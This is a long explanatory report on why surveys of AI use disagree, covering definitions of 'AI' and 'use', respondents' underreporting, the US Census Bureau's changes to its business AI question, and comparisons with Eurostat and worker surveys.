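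Gallup also asked whether people had used the product, which is not quite the same as using the AI in it. Someone who opens a streaming service to watch a film they have already chosen may never look at the recommendations. They have used a product with embedded AI (AI built into something else), but it is a stretch to say they have used AI.

A narrower definition shrinks the gap but doesn't close it. Suppose only virtual assistants count, out of the six products. Gallup reports that 71% of those who said yes to the first question had used one, as had 35% of those who said no and 47% of those who were not sure. Allowing for the size of each group, about half of assistant users said they had used an AI-enabled product, 35% said they had not, and 13% were not sure. In the formula from the first section, the chance that a user says yes would be about 0.5, compared with about 0.36 if all six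 products counted.

Gallup's list did not include chatbots, so the survey doesn't show how many of the 36% were thinking of ChatGPT. If most people meant chatbots by "AI", as the 2025 interviews suggest, many of those who said no were accurately answering a narrower question than Gallup intended.

People recognise some kinds of AI more readily than others. In a second poll in August 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans whether each of ten technologies was an example of AI. All ten could be examples. The share who said yes was 76% for a chatbot that answers customers' questions, 69% for a self-driving car, 63% for a tool that analyses medical images and 46% for a fitness tracker. As chatbots account for more of people's AI use, the average user should become more likely to report using AI, and reported use will then grow faster than true use.

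Pew Research Center asked about household devices differently in 2026. It first asked whether people had a thermostat, a doorbell or a vacuum cleaner at home. Those who did then read a sentence about what AI does in some models, with brands as examples, and said whether theirs used AI. Among all adults, 18% said they had a doorbell that uses AI, 13% a vacuum cleaner and 11% a thermostat. No more than 4% of the owners of any device were unsure. With this explanation, people don't need to know what AI is, but they still need to know what their own device does. The questions measure whether people own a device with AI, not whether they use the AI feature.

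### Reading, clicking and delegating

Even if people agreed on what AI is, they could disagree about what counts as using it. Until recently, using software meant opening it and doing something with it, but many people now come across AI without choosing to.

The most common borderline case is probably the AI summary above a search engine's results. Igor Chirikov, who led a survey of more than 95,000 US students, told Kapoor in an interview for the University of California that "when you Google something, you use AI". By contrast, the survey in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) instructs people to leave out these summaries when reporting what they use generative AI for.

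Pew avoided the choice in 2026 by asking separately whether people ever read these summaries. The survey's questions about AI gave very different figures, even though the same people answered them in the same week.

| What people told Pew in February 2026 | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| They interact with AI at least several times a week | 66% |
| They ever read AI summaries in search results | 60% |
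| They ever use an AI chatbot | 49% |
| They use an AI chatbot at least several times a week | 34% |

At least 60% of US adults use AI if reading an AI summary in search results counts, compared with 49% if only chatbots count. Another 10% were not sure whether they read the summaries, which is understandable when the summaries appear on the same page as ordinary results.

Many surveys let respondents decide what counts as using AI. In June 2025, Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* found that 57% of 1,163 US adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, and that 74% of those used it for internet searches or browsing. Some of them may have meant that they ask ChatGPT things they once asked Google, and others that they read the AI summaries on Google, which requires no decision to use AI. The Brookings researchers warn that people may disagree about what counts as use and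 may not know that some applications contain AI.

Features switched on by default cause a similar problem. Chirikov gives the example of grammar and editing tools, where a student is "just one click away from AI rewriting the whole piece". A student who accepts a corrected comma and one who accepts a new paragraph may both say they used the editing tool, and neither may think of it as using AI. The published part of Pew's 2026 survey has no general question about such features, but it asks about particular chatbots by name, even of people who had just said they did not use chatbots. Pew asked all respondents about ChatGPT and a random half about Copilot, which Microsoft builds into its office software. Within that half, Pew could count the people who said they did not use chatbots but did use Copilot. The Current Population Survey did not allow the same check for social media.

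"Use" can also mean having tried something once. In August 2024 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and 33% of adults said they had. In 2026 it asked whether they "ever use" one, and 49% said yes. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up should say yes to the first question and no to the second, so the new wording probably made the growth look smaller than it was. Pew also stopped limiting the question to people who had heard of chatbots, which could have made the growth look slightly larger.

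AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own after receiving instructions, fit the existing questions worst. Brookings distinguishes them from tools like ChatGPT that respond to prompts, and cites a 2025 Deloitte poll of finance and accounting workers in which 13.5% worked at firms that were using agents. The questions Pew has published from its February 2026 survey do not cover agents, though Pew has held back some questions. Fewer than 0.5% of people named agents as the first type of AI that came to mind.

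A person might give an agent one instruction in the evening and find eight hours of work finished in the morning. On a scale that runs from "almost constantly" to "less often", that counts as once a day, the same as asking a chatbot for a recipe. Gallup has already had to refine its scale for ordinary chatbot use, because its interviewers found that "daily" combined people who used AI once a day with people who used it many times a day, and the two groups differed greatly in how they used AI and felt about it. Adding more categories at the top helps with that problem but not with agents, because the number of times someone uses an agent is a poor measure of how much work it does.

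It is also unclear who the user is. If an employee sets up an agent that answers customers' emails, the employee uses AI, but the customers could reasonably say either that they use AI or that they don't. Pew's verb, "interact", seems to include them, while "use" seems not to. Some researchers would limit the question to people who know they are using AI, which would leave out customers who think a person wrote to them.

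### Users who keep quiet

A person can understand "using" and "AI" exactly as the survey team does and still give a false answer. Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, can affect even anonymous surveys.

Ling, Kale and Imas (2024), in *Underreporting of AI use*, examined whether underreporting could help explain why surveys of AI use in the same setting disagree by up to 40 percentage points. They asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their peers' AI use as well as their own. This technique, called indirect questioning, is useful because people who are ashamed of something may report it more readily in their peers than in themselves. About 60% of the students said they used AI, but they put the figure for their peers at about 90%. In its account of the study, the University of Chicago explains that the two figures should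 be about the same if everyone answers honestly and knows what their peers do, because the students and their peers belong to the same population.

If the 90% figure were right, a third of the students who used AI denied it. Their embarrassment would then also be a source of drift. If it faded over the next few years, reported use would rise from 60% to 90% even if no more students used AI.

The researchers then asked 98 undergraduates in a separate online survey to explain the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, some said that admitting to AI use was like admitting that you are "lazy" or cannot do the coursework alone, and one suspected students feared expulsion. Another thought only a small group relied on AI and everyone else had overestimated its size.

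That last explanation is hard to dismiss, because students see ChatGPT open on other people's laptops and hear about it constantly. Research on alcohol has found that students often overestimate how much their peers drink, and no one takes the higher figure as the true one. The wording may matter too. The Hechinger Report describes the 90% as the share who believed that the average student uses AI. If 60% of students use it, the average student does, so everyone could truthfully have said so.

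This objection about wording applies less to the students' answers about frequency. Imas says in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* that the students' median estimate of other people's use was four to five days a week, while the most common answer about their own use was zero to one. Students could still produce that gap by overestimating how often their peers use AI. The study is good evidence that students feel ashamed of using AI, but weaker evidence of how many hide it.

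In a list experiment, respondents don't have to guess about other people. Researchers show everyone a few harmless statements and ask how many apply to them, but not which ones. A randomly chosen group also gets the sensitive statement. If that group's average count is 0.2 higher, about 20% of people have done the sensitive thing, and nobody has had to admit to it. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates and estimated that almost three times as many had cheated with AI as admitted it when asked directly.

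Results for less serious behaviour are different. In July 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 2,500 people who take part in online studies for pay about whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete one (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 2026). Of those asked directly, 11.3% said yes. The list experiment gave 14.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both figures may still be too low, because in a separate group of 408 regular ChatGPT users who shared their chat histories, 68% had used it to help with a study at least once. This group used ChatGPT more than average, but the gap is so large that people in the survey may have forgotten a single use or not thought of it as help.

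The Vietnamese students were hiding something that could get them punished, whereas the online workers answered a question that also covered permitted uses. So how much people under-report AI use probably depends on where they are and what is at stake, and researchers should not apply a correction from one setting to another. List experiments also have problems. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that methods for reducing this bias sometimes confuse people or make a topic seem more sensitive.

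There is little sign that embarrassment about using chatbots is widespread among American adults. When Pew asked people who said they did not use chatbots why not, only 3% gave the fear of being judged as a major reason, and 85% said it was not a reason at all. However, anyone who had just falsely denied using chatbots would also have had good reason not to admit to that fear.

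## Why did the US Census Bureau replace its AI question in 2025?

The wording of a survey question can also limit which uses of AI count. From September 2023, the US Census Bureau asked businesses only whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". In test interviews in 2025, some firms said no even though they used AI in hiring, accounting or project management. That November, the Bureau widened the question and began a new data series.

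### A survey every two weeks

The question is part of the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Bureau launched in 2022 to track the economy in near real time. The sample is about 1.2 million US businesses with employees, excluding farms. The Bureau splits it into six panels of about 200,000 and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each firm receives the form once every 12 weeks for a year. Most questions cover the past two weeks, and a matching set covers the next six months.

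Few firms answer the survey. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) puts the response rate at about 16% in the first months of the AI question. By the winter of 2025–26 it was around 10%, according to the poster *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). The Bureau weights the replies to match the country by state, sector and firm size, but weighting does not help if firms that care about AI are more likely to answer.

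The phrase "in producing goods or services" came from the Bureau's Annual Business Survey. The 2018 edition asked whether firms used each of ten technologies for that purpose. Five of them, including machine learning and machine vision, were related to AI, but the questions never mentioned AI. The 2019 edition asked about AI by name. Dinlersoz (2024), in *Measuring AI Use by U.S. Businesses*, explains that the aim was to capture "significant" use of AI in production.

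When the Bureau wanted faster figures, it reused the phrase in a new question, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" The question listed machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples.

Bureau staff had tested the question in the summer of 2023, and most people understood it. The most common difficulty was deciding what counted as AI, so the online form linked to the Annual Business Survey's definition of AI as software that performs tasks normally requiring human intelligence. Some people, often in finance or accounting jobs, did not know what their company used. The testers concluded that these people would choose "do not know", and about one firm in ten gave that answer over the first six months. Those firms had 49 employees on average, compared with 34 for firms that used AI and 19 for firms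 that did not.

### What the old question left out

The share of US firms that reported using AI was 3.7% in the first reading, in September 2023. It rose to 4.6% at the start of 2024, 5.4% that February and about 10% in September 2025.

Readers could easily mistake these figures for the share of firms using AI at all, and the Census Bureau encouraged them to. The title of its 2023 article, *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services*, is accurate, but the article adds, "While it may seem like AI is everywhere, BTOS shows the opposite" (BTOS is the survey's abbreviation). The survey could not show that, because it covered only AI used to produce goods and services. Bonney and colleagues were more careful, warning that firms might not report incidental uses or AI embedded in other companies' systems. They defended the figures as a measure of more direct and significant use.

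The most vocal critic was Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards and spending software. In Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Kharazian calls the phrase "confusing econ-speak" and objects that it leaves out finance, sales and customer service. Ramp's own index, based on firms' spending on AI products, was 46.6% in December 2025. That figure can't be used to check the Bureau's, because it covers Ramp's customers, who are unlikely to resemble the average American firm. But the Bureau's interviews supported Kharazian's criticism of the wording, which doesn't depend on the index.

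Those interviews were meant to test a second set of extra questions about AI, which the Bureau was planning in December 2024. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Cognitive Interviewing for the Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2024) describes a plan for up to 30 interviews in two rounds. The main question was to stay as it was, and interviewers would do little probing on the existing questions. The second round ended on 20 June 2025.

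The Bureau later explained, in a passage quoted by Ramp, that some people in the interviews thought the question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as a producer of goods or services. Others said no, but it emerged later in the interview that their firm used AI to hire people, manage projects, keep accounts or do research, or had AI tools inside its ordinary software.

People who put aside the whole question needed plainer words. Those who said no and then described using AI in accounting had read the question correctly, so the Bureau could count them only by asking a broader question. The interviews can't show how many firms were in either group, because there were few interviews and the Bureau planned to give priority to companies that had already reported using AI.

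Some firms probably made the opposite mistake and read "producing goods or services" too loosely. From December 2023 to February 2024, the Bureau added a first supplement of 13 questions to the survey, which asked what types of AI firms used "in producing goods or services". Marketing automation was one of the most common answers, though for most firms it is not part of production.

### 17 November 2025

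On 17 November 2025 the Bureau began asking whether a firm used AI "in any of its business functions". The rest of the question, including the examples, stayed the same. The EU's business survey had never limited its question to production.

The new question's first reading was 17.3%, for the two weeks to 16 November. The last figure from the old question, about 10%, was roughly two months old because a federal government shutdown had interrupted the autumn's collections. The Federal Reserve (2026) calculates that the old figure had grown by 3.9 percentage points over the preceding year. At that pace, two months of growth would have added less than one point, so the new wording and anything else that changed would account for more than six of the roughly seven points between the two readings.

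The Bureau also attached its second AI supplement that day, which made the form much longer. A long questionnaire about AI might put off firms that don't use it, raising the share of users among those that reply. But the readings stayed between 17.5% and 19% when the supplement ended in February 2026, so the supplement was probably not the main cause of the jump.

There is no public sign that the Bureau fielded the old and new wordings side by side. A test would have been easy, because each panel represents the whole country and the Bureau could have sent the old question to a random half of one. It ran such an experiment in 2016 for its household internet questions. Kharazian reports that a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the change because it would mean losing the ability to track the rise from 2023 to 2025. A few weeks of overlap would have addressed much of that objection.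 Without it, anyone joining the two series has to estimate how much the new wording shifted the results.

The old question may also have become less accurate over time. If office uses such as writing and summarising spread faster than uses in production, it missed more users each year and understated the growth in AI use. That seems likely, given what generative AI does well, but without an overlap between the old and new questions, no published figure can show whether this happened.

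### The new series

The health-care consultancy Kent Applied compiles the Bureau's data into a running table, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which gives every reading since the change. The older figures in this table come from Bonney and colleagues and from Goldschlag.

| Period | What the question covers | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
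| Start of 2024 | The same | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | The same | about 10% |
| Two weeks to 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| Two weeks to 5 April 2026 | The same | 19.8% |
| Two weeks to 28 June 2026 | The same | 21.7% |
| Two weeks to 4 October 2026 | The same | 24.6% |
| Two weeks to 18 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 24.2% |
| Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | The same | 25.0% |

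Reported use rose by 7.3 points between November 2025 and early October 2026. The change of question had already raised the figure by about as much in two months. Treating the table as one continuous series would make AI use appear to more than double in thirteen months, while responses to the new question alone show a rise of about two-fifths in eleven months.

The shift was larger for big companies. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys at a time and found that about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes in September 2025, and around 30% did by February 2026 under the new wording. Growth in AI use over those months accounts for some of the increase. The rest makes sense if large companies have whole departments for hiring, finance and marketing, and use AI there before they use it in what they sell.

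The old question had also caused a small scare that these companies were starting to retreat from AI. A chart by Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, showed the share using it falling from about 14% to 12% in the summer of 2025, which seemed to support that view. Under the new question, the share has risen to 40.7%. It is now impossible to tell whether the summer dip was noise, a real pause or a fault in the old question, because the Bureau stopped asking that question soon afterwards.

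Even specialists can lose track of which question a figure comes from. A poster by Bonney and colleagues puts the share of firms using AI at about 18% in spring 2026. That figure comes from the new question, but the note under the poster's charts still defines current use in the old question's words, as AI "in producing goods or services".

### Is the new question already ageing?

The second supplement ran from November 2025 to February 2026 and received about 117,000 responses. It replaced the first supplement's long list of AI types with separate questions on techniques and on 15 business functions, and added questions about what employees do with AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025), which sought the US budget office's approval for the final version, cites interest in generative AI as a reason for the new employee questions.

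The results suggest that the old question combined different kinds of AI use. Among firms that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Production ranked near the bottom, below IT. Since 41% of AI users is about 7% of all firms, fewer than 7% of firms can have named production. Yet about 10% of firms had said in September that they used AI in producing goods or services. The most likely reason is that a marketing agency or a software company could count its marketing or IT work as the service it produces. If so, the old question counted both firms that use AI in production and firms whose product is office work.

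The supplement also shows that the new question misses some AI use at work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the working paper behind the poster, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function over the winter, but that workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. So in at least 5% of firms, and at least a fifth of those where workers used AI, the firm did not count as a user even though its workers used AI. The actual share is higher, because some firms had adopted AI without any worker using it for tasks.

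That gap comes from the words "this business". A manager whose staff paste emails into a chatbot may think that the staff use AI but the business doesn't. Where generative AI helped with workers' tasks, the most common tasks were writing or editing (85%), searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). A person can do all of these alone, without project approval.

A firm's answer may therefore depend on whether management has noticed employees using AI on their own. The paper calls these routes "top-down and bottom-up", and the main question is better suited to the first. The question has had this weakness from the start, so it isn't drift yet, but it would become drift if employees' own use grew faster than official use, or if managers gradually came to regard one as the other. Some of the rise from 17.3% to 24.6% could come from managers starting to count chatbot use that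 was already happening.

The examples were more clearly out of date. They dated from 2023, and until October 2026 they did not name any generative tools, although by then most people used "AI" to mean generative AI. One example was natural language processing, the field that chatbots come from, but a restaurant owner who uses ChatGPT to write menus has no reason to know that. The omission would lower the count only among people who read the examples as a complete list, and nobody has published a test of how many did.

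The Economic Innovation Group (2026) recommends running the supplements more often and putting AI questions in the Annual Business Survey every year. More frequent supplements would show whether the gap between what firms report and how their workers use AI is widening.

### "Super Intelligence or SI"

The new wording lasted eleven months. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the federal government. From 19 October, the Bureau asked firms about their use of "Super Intelligence or SI" and explained in brackets that this was the new name for AI. The question still covered any business function.

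On paper, a question about "super intelligence" (SI) measures the same thing as one about AI, because Trump's order gives SI the definition that US law already had for AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). But in its older and usual sense, superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so a firm that is sure it uses AI could be equally sure it doesn't use superintelligence.

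The Bureau also changed the question's examples. They now include generative AI for marketing, product design or coding, which the 2023 version omitted, as well as data analysis, customer-service agents, forecasting and pricing. The new examples should remind some firms of uses they would have left out, but the unfamiliar term "generative AI" might lead others to answer no.

Neither effect is visible so far. Successive readings come from different panels, so the fairest comparison is with the same panel's previous reading, six rounds earlier. On that basis, the two readings under the new name rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points, and the four before them rose by between 2.1 and 3.2 points.

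*More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" rose to 13.9%, though nobody has shown that the new name is the reason. If it is, most of the confused firms would probably have answered "no" before, since the share answering "yes" kept to its earlier trend. Alternatively, the new name may have lost about as many "yes" answers as the new examples gained. The Bureau changed both for every firm on the same day, again with no sign that it ran the old and new versions in parallel, so the published figures can't be used to separate their effects.

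## How much of the disagreement between AI surveys comes from wording?

The Census Bureau's new wording changed its figure by six or seven points, but different surveys disagree by much more. *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (Crane, Green and Soto, 2025) reviewed 16 surveys for the US Federal Reserve. The surveys' estimates of the share of firms using AI ranged from 5% to about 40%, and their estimates of the share of workers using it at work ranged from 20% to 40%.

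In a follow-up, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compared three US surveys from the end of 2025 and found an even wider range.

| Survey | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey (a group of economists) | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
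| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta) | Employees whose firm uses large language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Employees whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

Wording is only one reason AI surveys disagree. Its effect is hard to isolate because surveys with different questions usually also differ in their respondents, weighting and time periods.

### Counting firms or counting employees

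The Census Bureau's headline figure counts each firm once, while the Atlanta Fed's 78% weights each firm by its number of employees. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but account for 56.2% of employment. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, the rate of AI use would be 0.9% by the first method and 56% by the second.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that in the Census Bureau's survey for the winter of 2025–26, the share using AI was 18% when each firm counted once and 32% when firms were weighted by employees. Both figures use the same firms and the same answers, so the 14-point difference comes from weighting alone.

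That leaves a 46-point gap between the Census Bureau's 32% and the Atlanta Fed's 78%, which are weighted the same way, so weighting explains less than a quarter of the original 60-point gap. Allen thinks differences in the samples and in the unit counted are probably the main reason the three surveys disagree. The samples may explain some of the remaining gap. More than a quarter of the Atlanta Fed's 1,032 responses came from firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 2.2% of the Census Bureau's. Weighting corrects for firm size, but executives who join a survey panel may run firms that are keener on AI than others of the same size, and weighting doesn't correct for that.

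Surveys of firms are harder to compare with surveys of workers. The Census Bureau found workers using AI for their tasks at 23% of firms, which account for 41% of employment. The Real-Time Population Survey also gives 41%, but for the share of workers who use generative AI themselves. A firm counts towards the Census Bureau's figure even if only a few of its workers use AI, so both figures could be right only if nearly everyone at those firms used AI and almost nobody elsewhere did.

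The two surveys do not cover exactly the same workers, since the Census Bureau asks only businesses. Even so, either firms miss much of their staff's AI use, or people who answer online surveys use AI more than others do. The second explanation is less likely, because the online survey's estimate of ChatGPT use is close to that of a survey based on a random sample of addresses (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *Mind the Gap*).

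### Executives and IT managers

The Atlanta Fed's questions about AI also went to executives in Germany, where Eurostat runs its own survey of firms. Eurostat asks for its form to be filled in by the person in charge of IT, or by the owner or managing director at smaller firms. The wording is fairly similar, since both surveys list AI technologies and ask which ones the firm uses, but the results are quite different.

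| What German firms use AI for | Eurostat, early 2025 | Executives, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any listed technology | 26% | 65% |
| Generating language | 9% | 46% |
| Machine learning on data | 6% | 21% |
| Image recognition or processing | 7% | 15% |
| Creating pictures and other media | 14% | 30% |

Eurostat's item on generating language is the broader one, because it covers speech and programming code as well as text. If scope explained the difference, Eurostat's figure should have been higher.

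The executive survey is nearly a year more recent, and its results are weighted by employees. In the US version, removing the weights lowers the figure only from 78% to 69%. The US sample also heavily overrepresents large firms, and the German one may as well. Bick and his co-authors also point to question order. Executives report how many hours a week they use AI themselves before they answer about their firm, which may lead them to confuse the two. Someone who has just reported five hours a week may find it odd to say that the firm uses no AI.

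Executives may know more than other respondents about their firm's AI, which could explain part of the gap in the United States, where the Census Bureau does not specify who should answer. This explanation is weaker in Germany, because an IT manager should know what software the firm runs. Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Nobody has separated these causes, though dropping the question about personal use for a random half of the executives would easily test one of them.

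### The past month or the past year

The best evidence on how reference periods affect results comes from surveys that ask the same people about more than one period. In April 2024, an Italian survey of consumers found that 36.7% had used AI in the past 12 months, nearly double the 20.1% who had used it in the past month.

A Gallup poll of 23,717 US employees shows a similar spread, depending on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026) reports that 50% used AI in their job at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week and 13% every day.

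The time period matters less when a question is about a habit. The Real-Time Population Survey asks "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and gives no time period. In November 2025, 40.7% said yes and 35.2% said they had used it in the past week. People who tried a chatbot once last spring would probably answer no to a question in the present tense but yes to one about the past 12 months.

Eurostat asks in the present tense whether firms use AI, while the Census Bureau asks about the last two weeks. If wording affects firms' answers about as much as it affects workers', this difference should explain only a few percentage points of any gap between the two surveys.

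### Production or any purpose

Before November 2025, the US question was also narrower than the EU one because it covered only AI use in production. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (St. Louis Fed, 2026), by Alexander Bick and four co-authors, uses the European data to estimate how much this difference mattered.

Eurostat's survey allows an estimate of the effect of wording because it asks the same firms two questions. Firms first tick the AI technologies they use, and those that tick at least one then say what they use AI for. In early 2025 the EU averages were about 20% for any purpose and 4% for production, a ratio of about five to one. Among firms that used AI, 35% used it for marketing or sales, 31% for organising the business, 23% for accounting and finance, and 21% for production.

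European countries where a larger share of firms use AI in production also tend to have a larger share using it for any purpose (the correlation is 0.86). Bick and his co-authors used this relationship to predict what a broader question would have found in the United States. In early 2025, 7% of US firms used AI in production, which predicts 34% for any purpose, about the same as the Netherlands. By October 2025, the Census Bureau measured 10% in production, which predicts 45.4%. When the Bureau asked the broader question in November, it found 17%.

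A narrower scope cannot be the only reason US figures were low. If it were, the new question should have produced a figure near 45%. The US figure for any purpose was about 1.7 times the figure for production, while in Europe it was five times the production figure.

Firm size explains little of this gap. Eurostat's figures exclude firms with fewer than ten employees. Excluding them from the US survey too lowers the prediction for early 2025 from 34% to 30% and raises the November measurement from 17.3% to 19.4%. The prediction is still more than ten points above the measurement, and the gap is larger if the prediction starts from October.

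The new US question may still miss a lot of AI use, because it is one general question with a few examples, while Eurostat has a list. Worker surveys support this explanation. Early in 2026, 43% of US workers used generative AI for their job, compared with 32% in six European countries. It would be odd for US workers to be well ahead of European workers while US firms were level with European firms or slightly behind. In European countries that have both kinds of survey, the share of workers who use AI is on average only four points higher than the share of firms. If the same were true in the United States, about 40% of US firms would use AI.

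The other possibility is that the European ratio does not apply to the United States, because production means different things in the two surveys. Eurostat's examples are mostly industrial, such as predictive maintenance, cameras that find defects and robots that assemble parts. A law firm that drafts contracts with AI would probably not think they applied to it. But the Census Bureau's winter supplement suggested that some firms answering the old US form counted office work as the service they produce. If so, the 7% already included firms that Eurostat would have placed under other headings, and multiplying it by the European ratio counts them again.

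Both explanations are probably partly right, which would put the true US figure between the measurement and the prediction. The St. Louis Fed article concludes that the puzzle of low AI use by firms and high use by workers was "mostly illusory" once the narrow US question is taken into account, but that conclusion relies on the prediction. In the measurements, widening the question reduced the gap between workers and firms from about 31 points to about 24.

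### Eurostat's list of technologies

A list of technologies reminds people of things they might not have thought of as AI. The best US evidence for this comes from the Census Bureau's first AI supplement, in the winter of 2023–24, which asked about 18 technologies. In the supplement, 8.8% of firms reported using AI in producing goods or services, compared with 5.0% on the single question at the same time. The supplement also covered the past six months instead of two weeks, so the list may not explain the whole difference. If a list raised the November 2025 figure of 17% in the same proportion, the result would be about 30%, much closer to the prediction from European data. This rough calculation suggests that the format of the question could matter about as much as its scope.

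A survey that lists types of AI misses any that are not on the list. In 2025 Eurostat added an eighth item, for AI that generates pictures, video or sound, and it was immediately the second most common. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports that 9.5% of EU firms ticked it, compared with 11.8% for analysis of written language and 8.8% for generating language. Eurostat seems to have added programming code to the item on generating language at about the same time, since the notes to the 2024 survey reproduced in EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* do not mention it.

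The share of EU firms using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, and some of that rise could come from the longer list. The new item is very unlikely to account for the whole 6.5-point increase, even though 9.5% of firms ticked it. That would require enough of those firms to use nothing else on the list, and many firms that make pictures with AI must also write text with it. The EU figure had also already risen by more than five points between 2023 and 2024, when the list did not change. Image and video tools improved a lot between 2024 and 2025, so some of the firms that ticked the new item had only just started using them.

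Anyone with the individual answers could work out the effect by counting the firms that ticked only the eighth box. National statistical offices hold those answers but send Eurostat only totals, so outside researchers cannot do the calculation.

### Naming products

Surveys of workers name products more often than technologies. The Real-Time Population Survey defines generative AI and gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Its question copies the one the Census Bureau used between 1984 and 2003 to ask about computers at work.

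Surveys that list more products count more users, mainly because they include AI inside other software. Verasight's *Nearly half of Americans haven't used any AI tools for work* (2025) reports that 34% had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT for work, 27% had used AI features in programs like Google Docs or Microsoft 365, and 17% had used a writing tool such as Grammarly. Overall, 54% had used at least one tool on the list, 20 points more than had used a chatbot. Verasight did not report how the same people would have answered a general question about AI, so the survey shows how much the definition of an AI tool affects the result, but not how much naming specific tools does.

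Names may also attract false answers from people who tick whatever sounds familiar. Blue Rose Research's *Broad AI usage questions with June 2025 pulse point* checks for this by including a fictional service, "Clarity by Axiom AI", in its list of AI services. The share of people who claim to have used it gives some idea of how many ticks for the less popular real services are mistakes. The check covers only people who have already said that they use AI, so it cannot catch AI users who say they don't use it.

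### The one good randomised test

Almost all of this evidence compares different surveys, or one survey before and after several things changed. Randomised tests of how to ask about AI use are rare, and the best one concerns question order.

Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, describe an experiment in the August 2025 round of the Real-Time Population Survey, which had about 5,000 respondents. Earlier rounds first asked whether people had heard of generative AI, then asked only those who had whether they used it. In August, a random group got the questions in that order. The survey asked everyone else about use straight away, then asked those who said no for a reason, with "had not heard of it" as one option.

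In the group that got the old order, 79.6% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% in the other group. Among people who had heard of it, the share who used it was similar in both groups, so the old order missed users as well as non-users. Reported use is therefore about a ninth higher with the new order (88.4 / 79.6 = 1.11). The economists adjusted their 2024 figures to match, which added five to six points.

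The economists suspect that some people denied having heard of generative AI because they guessed that a no would mean fewer questions. The old awareness figures support this. The share who had heard of generative AI was 79.4% in August 2024 and almost exactly the same a year later, even though the use of AI at work had grown a lot. If the question had measured awareness, the figure should have gone up. They repeated the experiment early in 2026 in their seven-country survey, with similar results.

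The effect is about as large as the whole rise from the Census Bureau's change of wording, and it came from a question that was not about use. But the test does not address the larger disputes over scope, reference periods and lists. Neither the Census Bureau nor Eurostat appears to have published a randomised test of any of these for AI.

### Where the surveys agree

Surveys that give different estimates of how many people use AI often show the same countries and industries using it most. In 2024 the European Working Conditions Survey interviewed about 36,600 workers in 35 countries face to face and asked whether they used "artificial intelligence that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations" at work, giving ChatGPT, Midjourney and three other products as examples. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) reports that 12% said yes. The question could include recommendation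 systems as well as generative AI, although the examples probably led most people to think of chatbots. It also counts only use that workers are aware of.

Henseke compared the answers with Eurostat's firm survey in 303 combinations of country and industry, and found a correlation of 0.86. This is impressive for two surveys that asked different people about differently defined technology, but less surprising given how much industries differ, since any sensible question would find more AI in software companies than in restaurants. Henseke also found that 13.8% of employees in comparable organisations used AI, against 13.5% of firms in Eurostat's survey. This match is closer, but it is weaker evidence that the surveys agree, because a share of workers and a share of firms have no particular reason to be equal.

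Other European figures for workers are much higher than 12%. A telephone survey in 2024 and 2025 found that 30% of EU workers had used "AI-powered tools" for work at least once in 12 months. The later date, the longer period and the vaguer term could each have raised the figure.

Two of Allen's US surveys show the same pattern, with very different levels and nearly the same order.

| Industry, late 2025 | Firms that use AI | Workers who use generative AI |
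|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | 21% |

Wording can still change a ranking. Firms with one to four employees were more likely than average to report using AI under the Census Bureau's old question, but less likely under the new one. The old question asked about using AI to produce goods or services, and a consultant working alone may see all of their work as producing a service. The change of question also raised the figure for manufacturing by 159% and the figure for professional services by 47%, so the gap between the two industries shrank in relative terms.

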